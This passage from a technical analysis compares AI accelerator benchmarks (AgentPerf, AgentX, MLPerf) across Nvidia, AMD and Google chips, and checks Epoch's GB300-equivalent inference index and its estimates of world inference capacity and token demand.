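MLCommons had verified the GB300's result by then, but not Vera Rubin's. The GB300 result is surprisingly low, at one request per chip. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's weights would take up about 1.4 TB, or 29 GB on each of the 48 chips, leaving most of the memory free. The setup or software may have limited the GB300 more than its hardware did. If so, the comparison overstates how much better the new chip is.

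The speed floor may add to the gap. The GB300 delivered 56 tokens per second per user in its run, so it could perhaps have served a few more requests before slowing to the floor of 50. Benchmarks that test only certain numbers of requests can skip the number at which a system just meets the floor.

### TEAS: a map of trade-offs

The TEAS benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College does not choose one speed or one measure for everyone. EPCC announced it on 1 September 2026, with funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It covers hardware beyond the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell, such as Cerebras's processor, which is the size of a silicon wafer.

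Results from AgentX support the TEAS team's decision not to rank hardware on a single scale. For Kimi K3, Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X gave better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 when requests took 40 to 60 seconds from start to finish. The advantage held for only part of the curve, and the two systems used different software. For MiniMax M3, Nvidia's chips were far ahead of AMD's. A buyer who knew only the average of these results could easily choose the wrong system.

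Such differences between models also affect Epoch's estimate of the world's inference capacity, because the total then depends on which models operators actually run.

### Measured ratios and Epoch's factor of 25

The table below compares measurements of Nvidia's newer chips with the index. All the measured ratios come from agentic tests, but the tests compare different chips and measure different things.

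| Test | Model | Chips | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | not specified | GB300 and H100 | capacity per chip | 25 |
| AgentPerf | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 and H200 | agents per chip | 41 |
| AgentPerf | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 and H200 | agents per megawatt | 24 |
| AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 and H200 | throughput per megawatt | up to 15 |
| AgentX | Kimi K3 | Blackwell and Hopper | throughput per megawatt | up to 80 |
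| AgentX | Qwen 3.5 397B | B300 and H100 | performance per dollar | 12 |

Nvidia supplied the ratios of 15 and 80. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports the ratio of 80 at about 215 tokens per second per user. The ratio of 12 comes from Quilici and colleagues.

Epoch's ratio of 25 compares chips, so the relevant AgentPerf figure is its per-chip ratio of 41. AgentPerf's per-megawatt ratio of 24 is close to Epoch's only by coincidence, since the units differ. The older chip in AgentPerf's comparison is an H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. The GB300's lead over an H100 should be even larger, because DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights don't fit in one H100 server.

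In SemiAnalysis's agentic tests with Qwen 3.5, the H200 did 3.2 to 5.1 times as much work as the H100. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 would beat the H100 by a factor of about 130 to 210. That estimate is unreliable because it combines different models and speeds. Still, it shows that AgentPerf is far from confirming the figure of 25, although both put the GB300 far ahead.

#### Why the H200 served so few agents

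An eight-chip H200 server handles about 11 agents, or 1.4 per chip, and lack of room for their caches probably isn't what limits it. Each H200 holds about 100 GB of weights, whether eight chips share a 4-bit copy or sixteen share an 8-bit copy, which leaves about 41 GB. Based on the B300's measured cache, that would fit about 1.3 million tokens per chip, enough for 48 requests of AgentPerf's average length or ten of the longest.

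Memory capacity could still be the limit if the software used it inefficiently. Quilici and colleagues note that tensor parallelism can leave a full copy of the cache on every chip. The server would then have room for only the same 1.3 million tokens. That is enough for ten of the longest requests, close to the measured number of agents.

Memory bandwidth is another possible limit. Reading 100 GB of weights takes an H200 about 21 milliseconds at its rated bandwidth, or 28 milliseconds at 75 percent of it, the share Erdil assumes for the H100. At 30 tokens per second, a decode step that produces one token can take at most 33 milliseconds, which leaves little time for reading caches and exchanging results. A small batch would finish sooner because it would use fewer experts. A GB300 in a rack of 72 reads only about 11 GB of weights, which takes less than 2 milliseconds.

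If bandwidth was the limit, the H200 was running close to the speed at which its capacity collapses, and a ratio of 41 is unsurprising. Lowering the target to 20 tokens per second would allow 50 milliseconds per step and should help the H200 more than the GB300. Callahan's figures fit this, since they imply that the lower target raises the H200's agents per megawatt by about 75 percent and the GB300's by 49 percent. Good speculative decoding would also help, by producing several tokens each time the weights are read.

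Both explanations involve the hardware, but better settings could reduce either effect. The H200 would need to serve 2.3 agents per chip, 64 percent more than it did, for the GB300's lead to fall to 25. Nvidia had not tuned the H200's configuration, so an improvement of that size seems possible, though Artificial Analysis does not estimate how much better the chip could do.

#### What the AgentX ratios add

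Nvidia's AgentX result for the same two chips is lower, at up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt. AgentPerf's figures imply that the GB300 uses 1.74 times as much power as the H200, which would make this about 26 times the throughput per chip. The conversion is rough because Nvidia may count the power of more equipment than Artificial Analysis does. The 15 is also probably the most favourable point on the curve, since Nvidia reports it as "up to" 15.

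The Kimi K3 ratio of 80 is the least useful for judging the index. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 need specially tuned low-level code for this model, which nobody had written. The ratio therefore reflects both the newer chips' better hardware and the missing code for the older ones. Operators may lack that code too, so the ratio could describe their actual choice quite well. But Epoch's index compares the chips' capacity, and the missing code is a separate problem that programmers could fix.

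The Qwen 3.5 result is the most direct check on Epoch's figures for the H100. A B300 provided 12 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Epoch's ratios imply that it has about 13 times the capacity per chip. If a B300 costs twice as much per hour to run as an H100, the Qwen result works out to 24 times the performance per chip, almost double Epoch's estimate. If it costs only 10 percent more, the result is about 13 times, which matches the estimate.

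The measurements suggest that 2.5, the ratio of the GB300's 8-bit FLOP/s to the H100's, is far too small a performance ratio for large models running agents. They don't establish that 25 is right, because none of them compares the two chips on a per-chip basis with the same model, the same speed and similar effort spent on tuning. Such a test is possible with existing equipment, although the largest models would need several H100 servers working together.

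#### Chips and models that nobody has tested

Even chips in the benchmarks lack results at some speeds. For example, SemiAnalysis has no H200 result for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 103 tokens per second per user or above, so it cannot calculate the GB300's lead over the H200 there. The missing result doesn't mean that the H200 cannot reach those speeds, and counting it as zero would make the ratio infinite.

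Test coverage is thinner for chips from companies other than Nvidia. AgentPerf and AgentX both launched with only Nvidia and AMD systems, although SemiAnalysis planned to add Google's TPUs to AgentX later in the year. Epoch's sales data also include chips from Amazon and Huawei. For a chip without agentic test results, the index can be checked only indirectly. If it predicted the measured ratios between tested chips with different amounts of memory and different links, that would be more reason to trust it for untested chips. This assumes that the untested chips' specifications are right and that their software is about as good as the tested chips' software.

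Proprietary models are even harder to test because outsiders cannot install them on a chip of their choice. MLPerf Endpoints can measure a company's service through its API, but outsiders can't calculate throughput per chip unless the company discloses how many chips it used. SemiAnalysis instead uses Kimi K3 as a stand-in because it believes the model's 2.8 trillion parameters put it in the same size range as Anthropic's largest models.

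A model's demands on a chip depend only partly on its size. In the earlier examples, Llama-3-70B needs about nine times as much cache per token as Kimi K2.6, although Kimi K2.6 has about 14 times as many weights. Even an accurate estimate of a proprietary model's size would therefore not be enough to determine how many of its users could share a chip.

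## How software, number format and choice of model change the comparison

A score calculated from specifications changes only when the specifications or the assumed workload change, while real output is less stable. Operators have got two to four times as much work from the same chips by installing newer software or adding storage. The ranking of two chips can also flip when the operator stores the model in fewer bits or picks a different model.

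### Newer software on the same chips

MLPerf Inference is MLCommons' older benchmark for data-centre systems. In the round published on 1 April 2026, the GB300 rack produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens with DeepSeek-R1 as in its first results six months earlier, according to Nvidia. The hardware had not changed. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, achieved the gain through software. Other tests on the GB300 improved less:

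| Test | First results (tokens per second per chip) | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with speed limits | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no speed limits | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with speed limits | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no speed limits | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

The tests with limits require a minimum output speed and set a maximum wait for the first token. Meeting those limits initially cut the GB300's DeepSeek-R1 throughput by half, but by April it cut throughput by only 18 percent. Much of the 2.77-fold gain therefore came from serving more users within the limits. An operator running overnight jobs, which don't need quick responses, would have seen a gain closer to 1.68-fold.

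Nvidia mainly credits faster kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, and a better division of prompts among the chips. Merging several kernels into one also reduces the time the chip spends starting programs and moving intermediate results in and out of memory. The division of prompts matters because, when each chip handles attention for its own requests, one chip with a very long prompt can keep the rest waiting.

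These gains also change comparisons between generations. When the GB300 first appeared in MLPerf, Nvidia put its DeepSeek-R1 throughput without speed limits at about five times that of Hopper systems. If Hopper's software had not improved, the same comparison six months later would have shown a difference of about 8.4 times.

### What serving software does

Some software features matter most when users want fast answers. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* attributes the 2.7-fold gain partly to several of these features, but Nvidia links them to a new DeepSeek-R1 test with a minimum output speed five times as high.

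One software feature runs prefill and decode on separate chips. When they share chips, a long new prompt can delay answers that other users are already receiving. Separating the two phases prevents this and lets the operator choose how many chips to give each phase. In Nvidia's earlier tests, the separation raised the GB200's throughput with Llama 3.1 405B by nearly half.

According to Nexithon Technologies, research on a serving system called TaiChi found that shared chips do better when users need a quick first token but can accept slower output after that, while separate chips do better when the priorities are reversed. TaiChi served up to 40 percent more requests within the time limits than the best version of either arrangement.

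Another feature is multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which extra components of the large model, rather than a separate small model, guess upcoming tokens. Nvidia's version guesses up to three additional tokens per step.

*The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction cut the GB300's cost at 150 tokens per second per user from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, a factor of 21. The saving can be much larger than the gain in tokens per step from three extra guesses because the chips can also serve more users at once. At 150 tokens per second, a step that produces one token per user must finish in 6.7 milliseconds. If each step produced 2.5 tokens on average, it could take 16.7 milliseconds, which would leave time to process a much larger batch.

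The choice of program can determine which company's chip gives better performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200 at 8-bit precision, with each system spread over several servers. The two gave similar performance per dollar when both ran the open-source program SGLang, but the B200 did better with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. On single servers running SGLang, the MI355X gave better value.

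Results can change within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* also covers a fixed-length test of Qwen 3.5. Compared with the results of 18 September 2026, the cost per million tokens fell by 38 percent on the B200, to $0.044, and by 81 percent on the GB200, to $0.069. These figures imply that the GB200 went from about five times as expensive per token as the B200 to 1.6 times as expensive. Assuming that SemiAnalysis kept its hourly prices fixed, software and settings explain the whole change.

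### Number format and price: Google's TPUv7

Google's TPUv7 has 92 percent of the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic speed. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, published its first AgentX results on 5 November. They compare tokens per dollar on four models:

| Model | Format on the TPUv7 | TPUv7's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 8-bit | more than the GB300 in 8 bits at every speed, and at least level with the GB300 in 4 bits |
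| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of the B200, B300 and MI355X, but fewer than Nvidia's chips in 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | similar to the GB300, and 1.15 to 2.5 times those of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open, from Meta | 4-bit weights | competitive with Nvidia's chips |

For GLM-5.2, the ranking of the chips depends on the number format. The model has 744 billion parameters, so each of eight B300s must hold 93 GB of weights in 8 bits but only about 47 GB in 4 bits. Reading them takes about 12 milliseconds in 8 bits and 6 in 4 bits, and Nvidia's recent chips also do 4-bit arithmetic much faster. But Shan and colleagues warn that 4-bit numbers reduce answer quality. The TPUv7 is the better choice here for an operator that needs 8-bit accuracy, while one that can accept lower quality would get more tokens per dollar from Nvidia.

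For Qwen 3.5, the TPUv7 running in 8 bits matched or beat the GB300 even when the GB300 ran in 4 bits. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia responded by assigning engineers and AI agents to work nights and weekends on a better result. The first new 4-bit submission was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than the TPUv7 over most of the curve. Shan and colleagues expect that Nvidia could regain a slight lead in 4 bits but, for some models, not in 8 bits.

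Google's software was also changing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported the TPUv7's first independent results in September, with up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on single-turn requests using 8-bit numbers. Separate prefill and decode was still a planned improvement then, but the Qwen 3.5 result used it by November.

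#### Separating price from speed

A chip can win on tokens per dollar because it is fast or because it is cheap, whereas Epoch's index measures capacity per chip. To convert one into the other:

ratio of output per chip = ratio of output per dollar × ratio of hourly costs

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that, for very large companies that own their chips, a TPUv7 costs $1.03 an hour and a GB300 costs $2.31. Outside customers may pay more for the TPUv7 than it costs Google, so the table below also includes a hypothetical price of $1.50 an hour, with the GB300's cost unchanged.

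| TPUv7's output per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Output per chip at $1.03 an hour | Output per chip at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1.64 | 0.73 | 1.06 |

A TPUv7 that ties with the GB300 per dollar could thus have less than half the GB300's output per chip. It would still be a good purchase, but its arithmetic score of 0.92 would greatly overstate its inference capacity. At the higher price and with the 1.64-fold lead, the two chips would have about equal output per chip. The November results alone do not determine the TPUv7's capacity in GB300-equivalents.

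The same conversion applies to the earlier finding that a B300 gives 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on Qwen 3.5. SemiAnalysis estimates hourly costs of $2.26 for the B300 and $1.17 for the H100, so the B300's performance per chip is about 23 times the H100's. Epoch's figures imply a ratio of about 13.

However, the B300 ran the model in 4 bits and the H100 in 8 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* calls this an honest comparison of what operators can deploy today, but not a controlled study of the chips. If the 4-bit format accounted for a factor of 1.8, the hardware would account for the remaining factor of 13. That would support Epoch's figure only if Epoch used the same format for both chips.

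### Larger models and faster targets

On AgentX, the GB300 delivered up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. Nvidia attributes the difference to model size, since DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Model size may matter so much partly because of memory capacity. In a 4-bit format, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 800 GB and fits in an eight-chip H200 server, which has 1,128 GB. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 GB, so it needs at least two servers, which must exchange data over a slower network. Either model takes up less than a tenth of the roughly 20,000 GB in a GB300 rack, so all the traffic stays on the rack's fast links.

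But size is only part of the explanation. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the H200 also lacked code tuned for Kimi K3. And on the older fixed-length test, Nvidia reports that the GB300 leads by up to 40 times per megawatt with DeepSeek-R1, which is less than half the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If size alone determined the ratio, DeepSeek-R1 should have had the smallest ratio of the three models.

Both ratios are also "up to" figures, taken from the best point on the curve. Digital Citizen reported the ratio of 80 at about 215 tokens per second per user. But according to Nvidia, 215 is the GB300's top speed and well beyond what the H200 can reach, so the ratio must come from a slower point on the curve.

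SemiAnalysis's cost figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX show how much the choice of point matters. They compare the B300 and GB300, whose hourly costs differ by only about 2 percent, so nearly all the difference comes from speed:

| | Lowest speed | Middle speed | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, cost per million tokens | $0.037 | $0.073 | $0.121 |
| GB300, cost per million tokens | $0.009 | $0.028 | $0.179 |
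| Simultaneous requests on the B300 | about 12 | about 7 | about 2 |
| Simultaneous requests on the GB300 | about 530 | about 172 | about 1 |

Depending on which of these results one cites, the GB300 is up to four times cheaper or 48 percent more expensive. In a separate comparison with the B200, SemiAnalysis lists the GB300 as about seven times cheaper at the lowest of three speeds, but 12 to 20 percent more expensive at the other two.

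The advantage of a larger linked group can almost disappear on other work. In the April round of MLPerf Inference, Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* reports results for both the B300 and the GB300, including tests that used only part of the rack. Dividing each total by the number of chips gives these speeds in the tests with limits:

| Model | B300 server of eight (tokens per second per chip) | Part of a GB300 rack | Whole GB300 rack |
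|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7,552 | 8,064 (8 chips) | 7,994 (72 chips) |
| gpt-oss 120B | 12,555 | 14,973 (1 chip) | 15,233 (72 chips) |

Using the whole rack barely changed output per chip. The GB300 led the B300 by 6 percent with DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent with gpt-oss, far less than the 90 percent in Epoch's index. These results do not contradict the index, because the tests do not use long agent sessions and both models fit easily on a few chips. An operator whose work resembles these tests would gain little from paying for the larger linked group.

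Nvidia's comparisons of Vera Rubin with the GB300 also vary. On DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user, Nvidia measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt, and Koparkar reports 35 times lower costs per token. In the November MLPerf results for Kimi K3, with a minimum of 50 tokens per second, Vera Rubin had about 11 times the throughput per kilowatt. Neither throughput ratio describes the hardware in general, because the model, test and speed all differ.

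### Storage outside the chip

The median AgentX session has 43 turns, according to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source serving program. At the median input length, that comes to about 6 million input tokens per session. If the system reuses 95 percent of them, the chips process only about 300,000.

The storage company WEKA and Nebius tested one way to keep more of that input in the cache, and published the results in November 2026 with a list of recommended measures for inference. According to Nexithon Technologies, a server of eight B300s ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for eight hours in each of two configurations, with 512 active sessions drawn from more than 5,000 real coding sessions. One configuration limited the caches to the chips' own fast memory, while the other could also store them on shared NVMe drives, a fast type of solid-state storage.

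With the shared storage, the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour, and the share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44 to 97 percent. Without the shared storage, 60 percent of the prefill work repeated earlier work. The chips were busy but not productive, as NAND Research, the analyst firm that wrote the accompanying report, points out in *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026).

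Saved prefill cannot explain the whole 3.7-fold gain. Even if the chips did nothing but prefill, removing 60 percent of it would make them at most 2.5 times as productive. WEKA's *Turn Your AI Factory Into a Lean, Mean Token Machine* reports 2.4 times as many requests served, just below that limit, and 3.2 times fewer recomputed tokens. The rest of the gain may come from how the test counts output, since WEKA and Nebius recommend counting only successful output.

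WEKA sells this kind of storage and lists Nebius as a customer, so both companies have an interest in the result. The basic effect is still plausible. SemiAnalysis found that the fast memory of eight B300s holds 43 million tokens of cache. If the 512 sessions were about as long as AgentX's, they would need room for about 73 million.

The choice of baseline is more questionable, because most operators can also use the server's main memory. SemiAnalysis gave its B300 server 3 TB of main memory for caches. At the same number of bytes per token, that would hold another 96 million tokens, enough for all 512 sessions. A test against that set-up would show more clearly what the shared drives add.

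WEKA has made such a comparison with another partner. Oracle's *The OCI + WEKA Partnership* reports that in a test with 2,400 users, a system using main memory completed about 6,700 requests, while one using WEKA's storage completed more than 47,000. But the main-memory system could support only about 600 users at once, a quarter of the number in the test. With 500 users, the gain might have been small.

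Operators can also get some of the benefit without WEKA's product. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact · KV-cache layer* describes LMCache, a free program that keeps caches in main memory, on local drives or in remote storage. LMCache needed changes for agentic work because loading many contexts of more than 100,000 tokens at once could halt the system.

The measure also leaves out the cost of the storage. If the drives and their software raised the server's hourly cost by 20 percent, a 3.7-fold gain per chip-hour would become a 3.1-fold gain per dollar. That would still be a good investment and a larger improvement than Epoch's estimated 1.9-fold gain from replacing B300s with GB300s, although the faster chips and the extra storage address different limits.

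### Calculated and measured comparisons

A calculated index has a stable unit, which makes it better suited to estimating the world's capacity over time. If Epoch had instead defined a GB300-equivalent by the measured throughput of a GB300 running DeepSeek-R1, the 2.77-fold software gain would have lowered the scores of all other chips by 64 percent, unless their software had also improved. Changes in recorded total capacity would then reflect both purchases of new chips and updates to Nvidia's code.

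Benchmarks also have gaps that a calculation can fill. The Decoder notes that Google did not enter the TPUv7 in the April round of MLPerf and that AMD did not submit results for DeepSeek-R1. Companies choose which tests to enter and which numbers to promote, so even a large collection of results can be skewed. Specifications are less open to that kind of selection.

Measured results, however, reflect software problems, such as the H200's missing code for Kimi K3, and the effects of caches, routing and storage. A recent test with the model, number format and output speed they need is therefore more useful than the index to someone choosing between a B300, a GB300 and a TPUv7.

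Chip comparisons need recent results. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the GB300 as unable to reach 200 tokens per second per user with DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, but SemiAnalysis' results for the August version of the model include a GB300 system running at 234 tokens per second per user. A buyer who relied on the first result would have ruled out the GB300 for a service it can provide.

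Measured results should become a better check on the index as software matures. The GB300's gains were smaller with Llama 3.1 405B, a model almost two years old, than with the newer DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that developers had already found more of the available improvements for Llama. Tests on models that developers have tuned for all the chips being compared would reflect the hardware better than launch results for a new model, where one company may have finished its code first.

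## Estimates of the world's inference capacity from chip sales

On 18 November 2026, Li combined the index with Epoch's chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in one year, while capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic speed had grown 2.6-fold. Average inference capacity per unit of arithmetic speed therefore rose 77 percent.

An estimate of this kind is a sum over all types of chip:

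world inference capacity = number of chips of each type × index score of that type, added up

The result depends both on how many chips the five companies in Epoch AI's sales data sold and on how the index scores them.

### Why the two growth rates differ

How fast a fleet grows depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s and buys 100 GB300s. On the index, each H100 counts as 0.04 GB300-equivalents.

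| | H100-equivalents (arithmetic) | GB300-equivalents (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1,000 | 40 |
| 100 GB300s | 250 | 100 |
| Whole fleet | 1,250 | 140 |
| Growth | 1.25-fold | 3.5-fold |

With one old type of chip and one new type, the growth is:

growth = 1 + (new chips ÷ old chips) × (score of a new chip ÷ score of an old chip)

The growth therefore depends heavily on the ratio between the two chips' scores. The fleet's inference capacity would grow 2.25-fold if a GB300 had 12.5 times an H100's capacity, and sixfold if it had 50 times.

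The gap between the two growth rates also shrinks as the fleet fills with new chips. A second purchase of 100 GB300s would raise arithmetic speed 1.2-fold and inference capacity 1.7-fold. Part of the world's 4.6-fold growth likewise comes from the shift to a newer mix of chips, so it is a poor guide to growth far into the future. A new generation of chips could widen the gap again. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

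The worldwide figures imply a smaller difference between old and new chips than the fleet example does. If the figures cover all chips in service and none were retired during the year, the chips added that year had 1.6 times the total arithmetic speed of the older chips and 3.6 times their total inference capacity. The new chips therefore had 2.25 times as much inference capacity per unit of arithmetic speed as the older ones, whereas a GB300 has 10 times as much as an H100.

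A ratio of 2.25 is plausible because the older stock already included some Blackwell chips and the additions included many chips other than GB300s. For example, if GB300s provided 20 percent of the old stock's arithmetic speed and H100s the rest, GB300s would have to provide about 59 percent of the additions to produce Li's two growth rates.

Ignoring retired chips overstates growth in FLOP/s by a larger proportion than growth in inference capacity. Epoch AI's earlier trend in computing capacity, which uses the same sales database, does not subtract retired chips, on the grounds that capacity is growing much faster than chips wear out. If the operator of the invented fleet scraps 200 H100s when the GB300s arrive, FLOP/s grows 1.05-fold instead of 1.25-fold, while inference capacity grows 3.3-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

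### Uncertainty in the chip counts

Epoch AI divides the AI hardware revenue of Nvidia, the largest seller, among chip types, using estimated prices and Nvidia's statements about what it shipped. It then checks the result against Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. In the January 2026 version of the sales table, the H100 and H200 rows total about 4.3 million chips, and the Blackwell rows total about 2.5 million.

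These matches are reasonable for counting H100-equivalents, but the gap of nearly half a million Blackwell chips matters more for estimating inference capacity. At the B300's score of 0.53, 460,000 chips would provide about 245,000 GB300-equivalents. If the 4.3 million Hopper chips all scored like H100s, they would provide only about 172,000. An error in the number of recent chips can therefore represent more inference capacity than all the Hopper chips combined.

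The table's categories are also broader than the index's. Each quarter has a single row for "B300", which includes both chips sold in servers of eight and those sold as GB300s in racks of 72. The January version lists about 940,000 B300s, which would provide about 940,000 GB300-equivalents if all were in racks, but only about 500,000 if all were in servers of eight. Anyone converting these sales into inference capacity must estimate the split. The table also combines the H100 and H200, which raises a similar problem because the H200 did three to five times as much agentic work as the H100 in SemiAnalysis's tests with Qwen 3.5.

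Epoch AI gives a range for most of its estimates. Its range for B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 is about 461,000 to 638,000 chips, with a central estimate of 541,000. The range for Google's TPUv7 in the same quarter is proportionally much wider, from 24,000 to 78,000. Epoch warns against taking the Huawei ranges too literally because it has no revenue model for Huawei, and it gives no range for Amazon's Trainium2. None of these ranges covers errors in the index scores, which would make the 4.6-fold growth more uncertain.

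Some errors cancel out in a growth rate. If Epoch overestimated every chip's sales by 10 percent in both years, the totals would be too high but the growth rate would be correct. Errors that mainly affect new chips, such as a wrong estimate of the split between B300 servers and GB300 racks, do not cancel out.

### Epoch's other growth rates

Li's 2.6 is one of several growth rates Epoch has published for computing capacity. Some measure growth in the chips sold in a given period, while others measure growth in the total of all chips so far. They also cover different years.

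| Measure, in 8-bit compute | Stock or flow | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly sales | flow | since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Quarterly additions | flow | 2023 | about 6-fold |
| Quarterly additions | flow | since 2024 | about 2.5-fold |
| Newly installed compute | flow | 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.7-fold |
| World total | stock | 2025 | 3-fold |

Epoch AI describes the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total computing capacity, but calculated it by fitting an exponential trend to quarterly sales. The 90 percent confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1, and the central estimate means that sales double every seven months. If sales had always grown at one steady rate, total capacity would grow at that rate too.

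But Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth of 2023 to the demand for AI chips that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to Nvidia's new H100. Bogaart and colleagues write that signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

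When sales growth slows, growth in the total takes longer to fall. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 show this, with the total tripling while new installations grew 2.7-fold. The January 2026 sales table shows the same pattern over a longer period. In the following table, the amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents, and the last row is a hypothetical case in which sales grow by exactly 2.5-fold:

| Year to the end of September | Sold in the year | Total so far | Growth in sales | Growth in total |
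|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.8 | 1.0 | | |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.7-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 2025 | 11.6 | 16.5 | 2.9-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2026, hypothetical | 28.9 | 45.4 | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold |

Li's figure of 2.6 is close to the hypothetical growth in the total, so it is consistent with the slower growth in sales since 2024. It is also compatible with the 3.3-fold trend, because that trend includes the surge of 2023.

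The early figures also leave out AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which enter the table only in 2024, while Nvidia and Google start in 2022. Epoch AI considers the effect on the trend minimal because these three companies made up less than 10 percent of chip production in early 2024. However, in the table they account for about 25 percent of H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024. If they had the same share in earlier years, the trend since 2022 would fall from 3.3-fold to roughly 3-fold, which is still within Epoch's confidence interval.

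### Potential capacity and actual use

The 4.6-fold growth is in how much agentic work the chips could do if they all ran the index's workload. Companies did not necessarily serve 4.6 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides leading developers' computing capacity among research, training and inference, and only inference serves users.

How operators assign their chips can matter as much as how many they buy. If the operator of the invented fleet used all 100 GB300s for training, the capacity available for inference would stay at 40 GB300-equivalents. If, hypothetically, the share of the world's inference capacity that served users had risen from 40 to 50 percent during Li's year, the capacity in use would have grown 5.75-fold.

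Epoch AI's database also records chips when they are sold, which is before they are switched on. If inference capacity grows 4.6-fold per year and each chip takes three months to install, working capacity is about 32 percent below the total sold. If arithmetic speed grows 2.6-fold per year, the same delay creates a gap of 21 percent. A constant delay lowers the capacity available on a given date but does not change its long-run growth rate.

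### Is demand for tokens outgrowing supply?

Epoch compared supply with demand on 25 May 2026, more than five months before it published the index, so the comparison did not use GB300-equivalents. Bogaart and colleagues credit the comparison to Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who estimated how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce running Kimi K2.6.

Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025, together about 40 percent of the world's AI arithmetic speed, and assumed that all of them were in racks of 72. The researchers calculated how long a rack needs for the arithmetic and for moving data. They assumed that it can do both at once, by processing new inputs while it reads memory to write answers to earlier ones. For a GB200 rack serving requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, this gives:

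milliseconds per batch = the greater of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

B is the number of requests in the batch. The first term is arithmetic and the second is data movement. They are equal at 869 requests, so batches larger than that do not produce more tokens per second. With 25,000 input tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 requests.

The researchers then added speculative decoding, which they expected to raise total throughput 1.6 to 2 times, and estimated more than 600,000 tokens per second for each GB200 rack. To correct for real conditions, they compared their calculations with 111 InferenceX tests of Kimi K2.5, a similar model. The calculations fit the tests best when they assumed 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed, 30 percent of peak memory bandwidth and an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These assumptions lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second per rack.

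The 30 percent figure for memory bandwidth also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data. Because Epoch used the same percentage for all hardware, the method could not show how much a chip gains from being linked in a larger group.

For all the GB200s and GB300s together, the results were:

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
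| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Capacity falls 40-fold between the first row and the last, although the input is only 16 times as long. One reason is that the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length.

#### Estimates of demand

No public source counts the world's demand for tokens from large models, so Epoch AI used several indirect measures. Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably including input. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, that would be about 130 million output tokens per second. The research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second.

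The researchers also estimated how many tokens would be needed if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which implies up to 25 million output tokens per engineer per day at Kimi K2.6's prices. About 47 percent of the world's 30 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

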